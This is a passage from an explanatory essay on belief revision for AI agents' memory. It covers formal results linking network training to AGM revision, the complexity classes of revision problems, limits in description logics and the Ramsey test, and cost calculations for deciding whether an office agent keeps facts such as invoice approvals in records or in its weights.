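No comparable theorem predicts what a language model will believe after training. The closest formal result is for much simpler networks. Aravanis studies feed-forward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output. Each input is yes or no, and a threshold makes the output yes or no too. The network's "belief set" describes which combinations of inputs get a yes. In one example, a network learns to answer yes when at least two of its three inputs are yes. It starts by answering yes to all eight combinations, which is right for half of them, and reaches the correct rule after three changes.

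Aravanis had already proved that every training step in such a network is equivalent to revising by one sentence and then contracting by another. The newer theorem establishes this equivalence for lexicographic revision and a matching contraction, which satisfy the postulates for repeated change. It holds only if no answer changes during training and later changes back. Training often meets this condition, but is not guaranteed to.

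The theorems show that suitable sentences exist, and in the proofs those sentences are chosen by examining the network after the step. The earlier theorem therefore also applies to a step that makes the network worse. It can be used to describe what training did, but not to predict that a model trained on Ben's appointment will also redirect his invoices. Hase and colleagues cite one hopeful finding, that models in finetuning sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. This is a tendency, so developers can only measure it.

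### How hard exact revision is

A company could avoid these doubts by having a program revise a list of logical sentences exactly as AGM requires, but the amount of computation makes this difficult. The usual test problem is to decide whether a given sentence belongs to the revised beliefs.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, such as whether some choice of true and false meets a list of conditions. Researchers classify harder problems by imagining an oracle that answers any NP question in one step. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class:

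| Problem | Class | What the class means |
|---|---|---|
| Dalal's revision, which changes as few basic facts as possible | Θ₂ᴾ-complete | A fast program needs a number of oracle calls that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. |
| A sequence of revisions of mixed kinds | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | A fast program may need many more calls, but still a polynomial number. |
| Satoh's revision, which rules out any change that includes a smaller sufficient one | Π₂ᴾ-complete | The program must confirm that every case has a solution, and finding each solution is itself an NP problem. |
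| Nested "what if" questions that include negation | PSPACE-complete | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, but the time may be much longer. |

The results for Dalal and Satoh appear in *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017), and the result for sequences appears in *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021). According to *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009), Eiter and Gottlob proved in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (1992) that several approaches to revision are Π₂ᴾ-complete. The last row comes from *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1993). Simpler sentences do not always make revision easier. Dalal's revision stays just as hard when every condition joins at most two basic statements and leaves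 at most one unnegated, although a program can quickly tell whether such conditions can all be true together.

None of these problems has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, which remains an open question. Even if P does not equal NP, they might not need exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have supported the claim that they do, but it is false, as Fortnow explains in his post on the new satisfiability algorithm.

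Worst cases may also be rare in a list of staff and invoices. For large systems, Almeida and Casals expect developers to need approximations, which may not preserve all of the guarantees. Kumiho avoids the problem by never working out what its records imply, so writing a new version takes only a few operations.

### Logics in which AGM fails

AGM assumes a logic at least as expressive as propositional logic. Many structured databases instead use description logics, which define categories and the relations between them, as in "every head of finance is an employee" or "a department has at most one head". As Park recounts, Flouris and colleagues proved in 2005 that some description logics, including those behind the web standard OWL, cannot satisfy all the AGM postulates. Kumiho avoids this problem by leaving out statements like these examples, and Park expects the problem to return if anyone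 adds them.

The failure is less general than it sounds. Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran show in *General Belief Revision* that AGM-style revision is possible in almost any logic whose sentences are true or false in possible worlds. It requires one extra postulate, which propositional logic satisfies automatically. But in weaker logics revision and contraction become separate operations, so a sound way to accept news does not give a sound way to withdraw a belief. Because the office has a limited number of staff, it can avoid the issue for its most important rule by writing "not both Ana and Ben" for each pair of people, which stays within propositional logic.

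Gärdenfors found another limit in 1986. It concerns the Ramsey test, by which an agent accepts "if A, then B" exactly when revising by A would lead it to believe B. Except in trivial cases, an agent cannot treat such conditionals as ordinary beliefs and also keep all its old beliefs whenever the news is consistent with them. Consider three agents:

1. One believes that invoice 12 has a valid approval and has no opinion about invoice 17.
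2. Another believes that invoice 17 has a valid approval and has no opinion about invoice 12.
3. A third believes everything that the other two believe.

If agent 1 learned that at least one of the invoices lacks approval, it could accept this and still believe that invoice 12 has approval. By the Ramsey test, it therefore already accepts the conditional "if at least one invoice lacks approval, invoice 12 has approval". Agent 2 accepts the same conditional about invoice 17. Agent 3 accepts both conditionals, so on hearing the news it would have to believe that both invoices have approval and that at least one does not.

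*On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* shows that an agent can keep both principles if these conditionals express how it reasons rather than describe the world. One lesson for shared memory is that when an agent predicts its own future beliefs, other agents shouldn't copy those predictions as facts. A company rule such as "if Ben is away, Carla signs" does describe the world, so agents can share it.

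### How much effort consistency deserves

An agent that could check everything would still have other work to do, such as processing invoices. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of coherence at all cost. People usually think about a surprising fact for a while and then return to what they were doing, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Hase and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, no comparison of editing methods had given each method the same amount of computation, so a method might score better only because it used more.

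*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* gives a test for a single check, which is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the cost of the look-up. Suppose a payment on an invalid approval costs 400 euros to put right, and a look-up that would prevent it costs 0.50 euros. The look-up is worthwhile once the chance that the record is stale exceeds 0.50/400, or 0.125%. If heads of finance change at a rate of 0.25 a year, this happens about two days after the last check. For a birthday card, where a mistake costs 5 euros, the threshold is 10%, which the record reaches after about five months.

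Having a model review its own work can also introduce errors. DeepSeek Flash left 12.8% of items wrong when it revised whole projects in a single pass, and 18.8% when it also reviewed its work. With only 18 runs per policy, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the model did sometimes spoil items that were already correct. In a related test, code that applied the rules directly made no errors and needed no model calls. An agent should therefore use code for any consistency check that code can do.

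### Choosing where to keep a fact

The same paper compares the cost of storing a fact where the agent can use it directly with the cost of storing directions for finding it. The comparison also works for choosing between training a fact into the weights and looking it up. For n expected uses, training is the better choice if:

T + n·r·L ≤ D + n·(c + [q + (1 − q)·s]·L)

T is the cost of training, and D is the cost of setting up the record. L is the loss from a wrong answer, and r is the probability that the trained model gives one. A look-up costs c and fails with probability q. A look-up that succeeds still leads to a wrong answer with probability s.

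Suppose training costs 80 euros and the model then gets the fact wrong 5% of the time. A directory entry costs 1 euro, each look-up costs 0.01 euros, and q and s are both 1%. If a mistake costs 400 euros, the expected cost per use is 20 euros with training and about 8 with the directory, so training is never cheaper. If a mistake costs only 0.10 euros, training becomes cheaper after about 11,300 uses. This assumes the fact doesn't change during that time, since each change means paying for training again.

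Together with the table of guarantees, this suggests a rule for placing a fact:

1. **If the fact may change, or someone may need to withdraw it,** keep it in one dated record outside the weights, give a named person the job of maintaining it, and have the agent look it up. Ben's post and the approval limit belong here.
2. **If the agent worked the fact out from others,** keep it in the memory store with its reasons, and recheck those reasons before any action that is hard to undo. The approval of invoice 17 belongs here.
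3. **If the fact is stable, in constant use and cheap to get wrong,** train it into the weights. The same goes for anything the model needs in order to know what to look up, such as that heads of finance change and that the staff directory names the current one.
4. **If an old belief in the weights keeps overriding a correct record,** train the model on dated documents about the change. Edit the weights only if that can't wait, and test the edited model before it handles any invoices.
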